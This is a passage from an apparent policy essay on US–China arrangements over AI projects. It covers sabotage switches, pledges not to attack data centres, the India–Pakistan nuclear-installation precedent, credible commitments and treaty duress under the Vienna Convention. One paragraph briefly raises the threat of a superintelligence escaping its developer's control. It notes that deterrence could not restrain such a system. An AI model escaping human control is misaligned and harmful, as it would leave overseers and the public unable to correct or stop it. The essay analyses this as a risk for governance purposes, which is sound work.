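Much depends on whether either government can shut down a project alone or both must agree. Suppose each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous one, and that they judge independently. If either can act alone, they will stop 19% of harmless projects and 96% of dangerous ones. If both must agree, they will stop only 1% of harmless projects but 64% of dangerous ones. The 64% is too high, because one of the two governments would usually own the project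 and might refuse to stop it however dangerous it was.

A temporary switch would make this choice easier. Either government might be able to pause a project for thirty days, but a longer shutdown would require a decision by an outside panel. A mistaken pause would delay research by a month, whereas a permanent switch would leave the owner of a harmless project almost as badly off as a missile would. Either kind of switch would need very good security, since a hacker who controlled it could disable a country's AI industry.

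### A promise not to attack

The two governments could also sign the opposite kind of agreement and promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States make this its official doctrine. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He sees the pledge as a baseline for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

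The rest of his strategy is partly meant to limit the damage if the promise fails. Each country would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and make its society resilient enough to absorb an attack.

India and Pakistan have had a pledge like this for decades. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January. They kept doing so after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025.

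An agreement not to attack each other's AI projects is easier to justify by consent than an agreement to leave them open to attack. Each government gives up an attack that would probably be unlawful anyway, and nobody has to show that the victims agreed to be harmed. But a promise not to attack also protects a project that is about to escape control. Pakistan could leave an Indian reactor alone and still deter India from using weapons made with the reactor's plutonium, but it could not deter a superintelligence that India had lost control of.

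The pledge would not remove the fear of dominance either, because a state that nobody attacks might come to dominate the rest. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals by committing not to "trample" them, meaning not to threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. They claim only that this policy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best.

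The commitment is hard to make believable. Suppose the United States spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. That government would also spend the 20, to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate everyone. Rivals therefore can't tell from the gesture whether the government is aggressive.

A penalty for breaking the promise would work better, but it would have to exceed 100, and a country that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Patell and Guest have more hope for something like escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word. The value of those assets might also have to be enormous. They add that a sincere government may be followed by an aggressive one, or become aggressive itself once dominance is within reach.

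The most reassuring commitment would make it impossible to trample rivals, perhaps through a built-in safeguard like the one Delaney suggests. But rivals would find such a commitment hard to verify, and even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world in which rivals are uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that China sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to trample China. The chance of China being trampled is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If American restraint lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage this way to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. China might still not trust the United States, but it might decide that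 a preventive war was not worth the risk.

In an explicit agreement, states could promise not to attack any project that was open to inspection and within agreed limits, and accept that other projects had no such protection. Governments would then have a reason to let inspectors in, since this would make their data centres safer from attack. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to their proposed treaty that begins with something similar. The United States and China would start by pledging not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later, they would tell each other where their data centres were and give notice of major training runs.

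### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have signed neither kind of agreement. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement is a useful precedent for talks about AI, but it does not restrict attacks on AI projects.

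The American and Chinese presidents held summits in May and September 2026, but neither government seems to have publicly committed to allowing or ruling out sabotage of the other's AI projects. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the two countries were not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A pledge not to attack data centres would require much less agreement about the danger, and either government could propose one without admitting that it had ever planned such an attack.

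### Signing under threat

Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence may still pressure reluctant states "into stabilizing win-win arrangements". If the pressure is a threat of sabotage, those states could later say they signed an agreement under duress.

This objection has some legal support, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties that a state obtains by threatening unlawful force. In *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, Rasmussen explains that the principle was meant to rule out treaties that make concessions to an aggressor in exchange for peace. He argues that various proposals for ending Russia's war in Ukraine would therefore be unlawful.

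Two states can make a valid agreement while each is able to destroy the other. The ABM Treaty is generally considered valid because neither superpower had threatened to launch its missiles unless the other signed. Whether a state signs under duress depends on what would happen if it refused. If it would be no worse off than before the talks, it is not under duress, however dangerous its situation. If refusing would bring on an attack, it is signing under duress, unless the other side was entitled to attack anyway. The parties would probably disagree about whose project was reckless enough to justify an attack, and so about who had signed freely.

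Smaller states would have less choice about joining. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring nearly every other country into their coalition by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. A country that refused to join would still be exposed to protective actions. Cyprus was in a similar position in 1960, and its government later complained that it had been forced to accept the guarantors' rights to gain independence.

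The United States and China could make their own consent freer by promising not to attack each other's AI projects while they negotiated. Either could then reject the terms without provoking an attack. The promise could expire after six months, or as soon as either side began a recursion. This would address a worry that a defender of MAIM might have, that one side would prolong the talks while its recursion went ahead.
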